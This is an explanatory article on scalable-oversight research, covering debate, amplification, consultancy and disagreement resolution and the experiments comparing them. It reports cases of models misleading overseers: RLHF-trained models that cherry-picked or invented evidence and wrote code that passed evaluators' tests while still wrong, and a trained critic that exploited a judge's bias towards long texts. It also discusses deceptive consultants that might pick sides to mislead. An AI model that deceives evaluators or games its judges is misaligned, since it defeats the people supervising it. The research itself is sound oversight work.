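# Debate and Amplification Experiments in AI Alignment: How They Are Built and What They Show

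## The oversight problem and the two methods

Debate and amplification are two methods for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate unaided. In debate, two systems argue over an answer in front of a judge who knows less, or reasons less well, than they do. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. Researchers at OpenAI described both methods in papers published in 2018.

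### Where feedback breaks down

Developers train language models (systems that read and write text, such as those behind chatbots) partly on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person rates the model's outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated outputs more likely. A cheaper variant uses another model as the rater. Either approach works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Otherwise, a convincing wrong answer is rated as highly as a right one, and on a hard task it may well be easier to produce.

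Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two small models. One answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, which evaluators could run and test for ten minutes. After RLHF, human approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also missed more errors. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY, under one of the two rewards, and by 18.3 points on programming. The first model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The second wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still partly wrong.

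Given an hour, most of these evaluators could have read the passage and settled the question, so the study shows feedback failing when people are short of time. The longer-term worry is about tasks where more time would not help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One person can neither do these tasks nor understand enough of them to judge how well someone else did. Evaluators could in principle wait for the outcome, but feedback from economic growth figures would take years. A quicker measure, such as user satisfaction, gives the model an incentive to manipulate users.

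Researchers cannot run a clean experiment on tasks like these because nobody could mark the results. They therefore build a small copy of the situation, using a judge weaker than the systems under supervision and questions whose answers they already know. They score results against these known answers, called the ground truth, which the judge never sees. For instance, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as the judge. They used no reference answers in the debate training, because anyone who had such answers for a real task would train on them directly and not need a judge.

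Every experiment of this kind assumes that its small-scale setup resembles the real oversight problem. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his group's debate research, Bowman (2023) hoped to train judges on questions that people can check and then have them judge much harder and stranger ones. He said that whether this works is a big open question.

### Judged debate

The basic game comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. It has five steps:

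1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts the debaters to win more often.

A turn is one speech by one debater, and a round is one turn from each debater. Papers count rounds differently, which can confuse comparisons. For example, Irving and colleagues call a debate "two round" when each side has made one statement.

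Their example question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

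The judge never hears most of what is relevant. Nobody mentions Hawaii, or how pleasant Alaska is in summer, and a debater who switched to Hawaii halfway through would lose, because the switch concedes that the first answer could not stand. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, far too many for anyone to look through, yet a novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score. Each player had every reason to leave that line of play if a better one existed, so the single game is evidence about the whole tree. (A formal version of the argument, in the terms of complexity theory, makes the reach of debate look very large, at least on paper.)

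Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, so training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. The argument is that a liar has to make every part of the story fit together, while the opponent needs to refute only one part. Irving and colleagues did not claim to have shown this, and they treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

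There are decent reasons to doubt that debate works. Judges may side with whatever they already believed, and an argument can rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Some dishonest arguments may also take little work to make but too much work for the other side to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this as a major obstacle for the theory. Bowman adds that his version of debate won't work if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

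A listener at Bowman's talk asked why anyone would make a model argue for something it does not believe, when peer review works without this. Bowman answered that we can usually assume people argue for a view because they hold it, but he did not want to assume this of a language model. A model asked which side is right may not choose the side that the evidence best supports. The judge is therefore in roughly the position of a criminal court, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

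### Amplification

Amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, gives the supervisor assistants. For example, a city may have to choose between two designs for its public transit system. A model could imitate a person's snap judgment of the plans, but that judgment may be poor, and data on how such systems perform in the long run take about ten years to arrive. Under amplification, the person starts by writing down smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each.

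Copies of the model answer the subquestions separately, and any question that is still too big is split again. Total cost, for example, splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city during the work. Construction cost splits further into finding comparable projects, estimating what they cost, and working out how this one differs. The person reads the answers and combines them into a verdict. This partly depends on values, such as how much risk is acceptable or how to trade costs now against costs later, which answering subquestions can't settle. The model then trains on the combined verdict until it can give a similar one without splitting the question. The improved model serves as the assistant for harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

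Amplification works only if a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than a single copy alone. Christiano and colleagues note that even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the team's answers are still worth learning from. Their evidence that real questions can be divided this way was an analogy with human organizations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies of a model don't have. Their experiments used puzzles that divide neatly, and a hand-written program did the dividing.

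Amplification and debate both break a large question into pieces that a person can handle. In debate, someone with a stake in the main question answers each subquestion, and an opponent can attack the answer. In amplification, an independent copy with no side to defend answers it. This removes a motive for slanting the answer, but the basic scheme doesn't reward anyone for catching a mistake.

### The first debate experiment

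The language models of 2018 could not debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained in advance to name a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, with the rest of the image hidden. On its own, it named 59.4% of the digits correctly. A second judge, trained on four pixels, got 48.2% right.

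Two debaters see the whole image. The experimenters assign one to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both declare their digit before play begins. They then take turns revealing one non-black pixel to the judge, so a game with six pixels lasts three rounds. The judge scores each digit based on the revealed pixels alone, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post on the paper, explains that the full image represents information beyond human scale and each pixel represents one point in a discussion. In the post's example, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share, and the honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

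| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, both digits declared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns show the share of games that the honest player won. In the middle column, the liar declares nothing and wins whenever the judge names any wrong digit.

Choosing between two declared digits is easier than choosing among ten, which could raise the results in the last column, but the honest debater had to beat every possible lie. The experimenters played out all nine lies for each image and counted the image for the liar if any of them worked. The declaration let the honest debater know which lie to answer. It also shrank the advantage of moving second. Without it, the honest debater in the six-pixel game won 81.5% of the time when moving second and 67.4% when moving first.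 With it, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%.

Most of the lies that still worked were false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this. Debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

The game omits several features of real debate, including language. A revealed pixel is always genuine, so the liar can mislead only by choosing which pixels to show, whereas a debater using language could also make false statements. Irving and colleagues deliberately gave the debaters more information than the judge, but no advantage in reasoning. The paper argues that if honesty beats every lie, a debater free to choose its side would learn to be honest, but these debaters were assigned sides and were not trained. Instead, a search program picked each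 move by trying 10,000 continuations against the judge's own network. This approximates perfect play but doesn't show whether training would achieve it. The judge also had no opinions about the world that could interfere with its decisions.

The OpenAI team also played a version with people. Two debaters who could see a photograph argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. The team found lying extremely difficult, but the games were informal and the team published no win rates.

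### Other things that go by the name of debate

Many papers with "debate" in the title study a different method, multi-agent debate. It usually has no weaker judge, and no model has the job of defending a wrong answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The copies usually ended up agreeing. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a version in which a majority vote among the copies settles any remaining disagreement.

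Researchers disagree about how much the discussion itself adds. *Debate or Vote* (2025) credits most of the gain to simple majority voting, though in the arithmetic test of Du and colleagues, voting without discussion reached only 69.0%. Either way, the result concerns how well a group of equals can answer. It doesn't directly show whether a weaker supervisor could tell that the group was wrong, which is the purpose of judged debate. The terminology is also inconsistent. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) classes both judge-based and voting systems as multi-agent debate, while Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) separate them in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

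A second mix-up is between debate as a training method and debate between models that are already trained. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for training. After training, the model can answer without debating, so the game stops after step two. Most later experiments are inference-only, meaning that they prompt existing models to argue without changing their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 taking three turns each. Human judges, chosen so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic, went from 41.3% correct before reading a debate to 57.6% after. Results were mixed when the judges were weaker language models.

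An experiment like that can show whether a judge benefits from debates between current models. However, its debaters have never been rewarded for persuading this judge, so they have had no chance to learn its weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters. In early runs without a word limit, the debater assigned to criticize solutions wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Prompting alone would probably not have revealed this, since the habit developed during training.

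## Roles, sides and baselines in a debate experiment

Two experiments with similar models and questions can reach different conclusions about whether debate works because they compare it with different baselines. To interpret the results, we need to know who speaks in each protocol, who decides which answer a speaker defends, and what the judge sees. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared six protocols using prompted models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. One of their questions is how many hours Joy will need to read 120 pages of a book if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The right answer is 5, and we will assume that the wrong answer on offer is 6.

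### Who speaks and who picks the side

The simplest protocol is direct answering, in which there are no speakers and the judge reads the question and the two options and picks one. If the debaters work from an article that the judge can't see, experimenters can run this baseline both without the article and with it. The version without the article is the floor, because a judge who does no better after a debate has gained nothing from the debate. The version with the article shows how well the judge could do with the debaters' material.

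In standard debate, the experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend. Alice has to defend the answer 5 and Bob the answer 6, regardless of which answer either model would give if asked. Debates in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study ran for three rounds by default. The judge saw the speeches but not the private notes each debater wrote beforehand. A variant called interactive debate lets the judge ask questions between rounds. Kenton and colleagues left it out because Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had found no improvement from it.

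In open debate, only one debater, the protagonist, chooses a side. It defends the answer the model would give if asked directly, and the opponent has to oppose it, so if the choices are 5 and 6 and the protagonist picks 5, the opponent has to argue for 6. Training would look more like open debate, since a model in training would pick its own answer.

Proposer and critic debate, as Elasky and colleagues run it, removes that obligation. The proposer writes its own solution and defends it. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree or disagree, and both can win. The judge sees one solution with two opinions about it and has to say whether it is correct. (The 2026 training study used a related game with a generator and a critic.)

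In consultancy, a model argues before the judge with no opponent. The experimenters assign the answer it defends, and in the 2024 study they ran each question twice, once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. The judge could question the consultant between rounds and knew that it might be defending the wrong answer. The experimenters told the consultant that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty."

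Open consultancy also uses a single speaker, but the speaker chooses which answer to defend. A model that can do the sum will argue for 5, so the judge will not hear a case for 6.

### The order of speeches and answers

Debaters can speak simultaneously or in sequence. In a simultaneous round, Alice and Bob each write a speech without seeing the other's, then read each other's speeches before the next round. In a sequential round, Bob reads Alice's speech before writing his own, so only he can rebut the other's final argument. Moving second helped the honest player in the pixel game, but Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between the two styles with language models. Their judges also did about as well after one round as after three, so perhaps the debaters made little use of the chance to reply.

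Proposer and critic debate combines sequential and simultaneous turns. The critic must see the solution before taking a stance on it, but in Elasky and colleagues' version, the speeches that follow are simultaneous.

Language models acting as judges often favor whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. If the correct answer always came first, a judge that favors first answers would look more accurate than it is. Khan and colleagues recommended judging every question twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of judgments. In the 2024 comparison, Kenton and colleagues found that randomizing the order instead gave about the same average accuracy, with slightly more variance. Both methods stop the bias from helping the correct answer more than the wrong one, but neither removes the bias, which was stronger in debate than in the other protocols.

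### How the baseline changes the finding

Suppose the judge of Joy's question can't do the sum and believes any tidy argument from a lone speaker. In assigned consultancy, the judge hears a case for the correct answer, 5, in one run and a case for 6 in the other, believes both, and scores 50%. In open consultancy, a competent consultant argues for 5 every time, and the judge scores 100%. If the judge picks 5 in eight debates out of ten, the same debates show a 30-point gain over assigned consultancy and a 20-point loss relative to open consultancy.

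Assigned consultancy misleads the judge by design, since half of the consultants are told to argue for a wrong answer. Open consultancy, however, can overstate the judge's ability. On an arithmetic question, a judge who simply trusts the consultant is right only when the consultant is, so the score mostly reflects how good the consultant is at arithmetic. Neither baseline shows whether the judge needed help, so the comparison should also include the judge answering directly.

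In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with open consultancy, which he considered a serious rival to debate as well as a fairer baseline. In his training method, a model picks a side and justifies it, a non-expert estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and the estimate becomes the model's reward. After training, the side the model picks is the final answer, with no judge involved.

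Roger thought this could work even if the model wanted to deceive its supervisors. Let *c*<sub>c</sub> be how convincing the model's best case for the correct answer is, and *c*<sub>i</sub> the same for the incorrect answer. If *c*<sub>c</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>i</sub> and the model knows it, a model that wants the reward has to argue for the correct answer. Assigned consultancy beats chance only under the same condition. Roger allowed an exception for questions where the judge can't tell good arguments from bad. On those questions, a deceptive model with a free choice could be wrong every time, while a random assignment would still be right half the time. He replied that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

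Roger also described cases where open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose that how convincing an argument is depends heavily on luck. The correct side's score for convincingness has mean ε and the incorrect side's has mean −ε, both normally distributed with a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. A debate compares one draw from each, so the correct side wins with probability Φ(√2·ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, this is about 56%. An open consultant who can't predict the luck does best by always choosing the correct side. The example assumes that hearing two arguments together doesn't change how convincing either one is, and Roger admitted that his assumptions were somewhat unrealistic.

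In another of his cases, which is easier to imagine in practice, a model that is free to choose its answer can work through a long calculation and then defend whatever answer it gets. A debater assigned to defend 6 has no reason to do Joy's sum honestly, because the result would hurt its case.

Akbir Khan, the lead author of the debate study that recommended swapping answers, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. A non-expert who hears one consultant might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational as readily as a proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge can accept only one of the two proofs, and comparing them helps a great deal in choosing the right one. So the truth could have an advantage in debate and none in consultancy, and Roger's argument would then lose its main premise. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very smart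 AIs, but said that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

A researcher who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments defended the random assignment in a reply to Roger's post. If a model is right 90% of the time, a supervisor can score 90% just by deferring to it. Starting both methods from even odds makes it easier to see how much useful information each one gives the judge. On this view, open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which models also choose their answers. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a baseline for debugging debate. That seems about right, because the comparison can show that an opponent helps a judge resist a falsehood, but not that debate is the best use of an untrusted model.

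Researchers addressed the criticism in later designs. Kenton and colleagues added open versions of both debate and consultancy. Elasky and colleagues made open consultancy their main baseline, and debate still outperformed it in three of their five model pairings.

### The 2024 comparison across nine tasks

The Kenton study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, and each question had two possible answers. In three of the datasets, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could read. These were QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset; BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a collection of very difficult science questions, in which the text was an expert's explanation of the answer. Debaters could quote from the hidden text, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine.

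In the other six sets, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Five were text only: school mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, logic puzzles, questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPQA without the explanation. The sixth, MMMU, contained college-level questions with images. On these tasks, the judge could be at a disadvantage only if it was a weaker model than the debaters.

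Gemini Pro 1.5 served as debater and consultant in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debaters spoke simultaneously, in speeches of at most 150 words. For each speech, the model wrote four drafts and submitted the one it rated most persuasive, a form of best-of-N sampling.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy on every kind of task. They were careful about this result, noting that consultancy was probably easy to beat because its consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with direct answering was less favorable:

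| Judge | Debate against direct answering, article hidden | Debate against direct answering, same text for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The middle column compares debate with a judge who never sees the article. All four judges did better when they could read the article than they did with any debate. So debate gave the judges some of the missing information, but less than the article did.

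The right-hand column is closer to the oversight problem, where the supervisor can often see all the information but can't work out the answer. Kenton and colleagues regarded GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges in this column. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, debate gave a small benefit or none. The GPT-3.5 result is only just significant and is one of several comparisons, so it is weak evidence. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

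The team then tried to improve the debates. Cutting the rounds from three to one made no significant difference, and neither did submitting the first draft of a speech instead of the best of four. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't help significantly. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict either had no effect or made it less accurate.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other twelve came from the question set about misconceptions, and half of those questions were ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to defend its answer by reading the question in its favor. More rounds of debate would probably not have fixed either problem.

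In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, it was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the image questions. Random assignment would have made it right on 50%. Kenton and colleagues built the open protocols from existing conversations. For consultancy, they kept the conversations in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. For debate, they labeled whichever debater had the model's own answer as the protagonist. Open debate therefore contains essentially the same debates and verdicts as standard debate, sorted differently.

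Debate no longer had a clear lead when compared with open consultancy. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on the tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both protocols, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. Much of the accuracy with open consultancy came from the consultant, since a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 88%, 84% and 71%.

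In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so a reward based on their verdicts would teach the model little about which of its answers were mistaken. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right, but much better at rejecting it when it was wrong. Open debate is therefore arguably better for a developer who wants to train a model out of its errors, even at the same overall accuracy.

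Finally, Kenton and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. Five debaters, including four different models, gave opening speeches against one another in 512 pairings. The team rated them on a version of the Elo scale used in chess, in which debater *i* beats debater *j* with probability 1/(1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>j</sub> − E<sub>i</sub>)/500</sup>), where E is a debater's rating. A debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins about 61% of the time. All five did better when assigned the correct answer. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when the article was hidden, but had little effect on accuracy on the other text questions.

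These results are for models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for later ones. A judge that reasons better might use the rebuttals that Gemini Pro 1.5 ignored. The debaters may also have been bad at lying, because their developers had used RLHF to make them honest. The judges had been trained to answer questions directly but not to assess debates, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that with some of that missing training, debate would outperform direct answering.

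### Letting the speakers change their minds

All these debates have speakers who can't concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens if they can. Their protocol borrows from human mediation and works as follows:

1. Two strong models, the consultants, answer a question independently and give their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the particular premise, step or subquestion that divides them.
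3. Each updates its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five rounds (the paper counts these as turns).
5. A weaker judge reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

In the debates used for comparison, each consultant had to defend its original answer for all five rounds. In another baseline, double consultancy, both consultants wrote five arguments without reading each other's. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 620 questions on which the consultants naturally disagreed and exactly one was right. They came from GPQA and two other sets of very difficult multiple-choice questions. The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

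| Consultants | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Always following the stronger consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize their method's 12.9-point gain over debate, and it won in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and consultants. The baselines make these results less impressive. Exactly one of the two consultants was right on each question, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better than that. With GPT-4o and Claude, two consultants who never read each other's work helped the judge more than two who tried to resolve their disagreements. Always following the stronger consultant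 would have beaten the new method on average, though a supervisor would first have to know which one was stronger.

The judge also rarely had to choose between answers, because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it almost never caught a wrong answer that both consultants gave. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate. But debate was designed to handle dishonest models. Two dishonest consultants could end the discussion by agreeing on a falsehood, whereas a debater always has a reason to object.

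Jiang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement resolution helps weak judges most. They added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the judges on each question set by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ranks. They suggest that stronger judges can learn something from an argument between opponents, while weak ones find it easier to check a consensus. But the judge rarely rejected a consensus, so weak judges may be accepting it rather than checking it.

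This comparison used only GPT-4o and Claude as consultants. The team left out GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking because the judges did not differ significantly in ability on that pair's questions. The method's average gain over debate was 21.3 points with the excluded pair and 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude, so the pattern across judges comes entirely from the consultants for whom the method helped less.

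## Making the judge weaker than the debaters

A debate experiment needs a judge who would struggle without help. Experimenters can create an information gap by hiding material from the judge that the debaters can see. They can also create a capability gap by choosing a judge who sees the same material but reasons less well about it. Debate has worked better with information gaps than with capability gaps, though capability gaps are closer to the real oversight problem.

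### What the gaps imitate

Experimenters usually create an information gap by hiding a text from the judge. The debaters read a story or an article, while the judge sees only the question, the arguments and any passages the debaters quote. The judge is then like a person supervising a system that has read far more than they have. In a milder version, the judge has the text but not enough time to read it.

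Experimenters can create a capability gap by using a smaller model as the judge, or a person who doesn't know the subject. Such a judge can read every line of a computer program and still not know whether it works. Experimenters can also restrict the judge's tools. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters a calculator that the judge lacked. Similarly, a real system might run code or search the web while its supervisor only reads the result. Experimenters can restrict the judge's reasoning too. Kenton and colleagues let debaters write private notes before speaking, but their judges normally answered at once, like a reviewer with little time for each case.

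Many of these experiments are variants of a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the model without consulting the experts, and the experimenters compare the results with the experts' own answers. For example, lay people might use a model to answer medical questions, and doctors would mark the answers afterwards. If the lay people do nearly as well as the doctors, the oversight method has made up for much of what they don't know. Bowman and colleagues used the design in 2022, with people questioning a model in open-ended dialogue. Most debate experiments replace the experts with a test whose answers are known.

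### Reading questions about a story

The longest line of work on information gaps uses QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset made up mostly of science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether two opposing arguments help people answer questions about a story they haven't read. They hired 14 writers, who produced 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The 194 judges could also look at the story, but only for 90 seconds.

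On about half of the questions, most hurried readers had chosen the wrong answer, and people who had read the whole story had also picked it as the most tempting of the wrong options. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotations, and 71.7% with the story, the quotations and the arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. So the quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

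The two arguments were independent of each other, so a judge never saw anyone answer a false claim. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals, one for each argument, written by ten new writers. The 16 judges were the better half of a trial group of 32 and had up to five minutes for each judgment. After reading the rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure didn't make the arguments useful either. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

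In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judges and used more experienced debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's undergraduate debate team. The researchers took questions from a harder part of QuALITY and kept only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer one.

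Each debate began with the judge stating a probability for each answer. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and debaters took turns until the judge chose to stop. A speech could have 750 characters, including 250 of verified quotation, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge's score was

S = log<sub>2</sub> *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes, and the second term makes the judge stop when further speeches would add little. For instance, a judge who gives the right answer 80% gains from one more round only if it raises the figure to about 83%.

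Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of assigned consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were equally accurate in debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to matter, or that their prompts didn't bring out these skills.

The errors support their view that debate should improve as debaters do. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often. Judges were also at fault in some debates. In a third of those they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after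 switching sides, before anyone could object.

Several differences could explain why this study found a gain and the earlier two did not. One is the baseline. Parrish and colleagues included the quotations in both conditions and measured what the arguments added. Michael and colleagues had no condition with quotations alone, and compared two experts with one who argued for a falsehood half the time. Their judges also could see the story only through the debaters and could ask them questions, whereas the earlier judges had the story in front of them and read finished arguments. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, they can't show which differences mattered.

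In 2024, Khan and colleagues applied the hidden-story design to language models and found that debate also beat consultancy when the debaters were models. They rated the debaters for persuasiveness, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This was encouraging because training would select for persuasiveness. However, debate's advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gain came from finding evidence for the judge, and less from better checking.

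The link between persuasiveness and accuracy also seems to depend on the information gap. In *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, where the judge was worse only at reasoning, more persuasive debaters did not make the judge more accurate. Persuasiveness ratings also depend partly on the judge, since debaters tended to get higher ratings from judges similar to themselves. For example, the GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater.

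### When the judge sees everything

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the full problem and a stronger model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. They used 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Programs counted as correct if they passed hidden tests, and puzzle solutions if they matched the target grid exactly.

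In each of the five pairings, one model served as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. The critic gave a first assessment, and two rounds of speeches followed. The main baseline was open consultancy. In a simpler baseline, the judge saw only the solution.

The table also includes scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), a later online version of the work. The last three columns show macro-F1 multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

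| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Solution only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
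| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with Gemini, 15.7 with Claude and 14.0 with the larger Qwen pairing. With gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pairing, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither statistically significant. The samples were too small to rule out gains of up to about three points for gpt-oss and five for the smaller Qwen pairing.

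Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. In the Gemini pairing, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates, and it almost never rejected a correct one in either format. Accepting wrong solutions matters most if the verdicts will be used as rewards.

### Why debate helped some judges and not others

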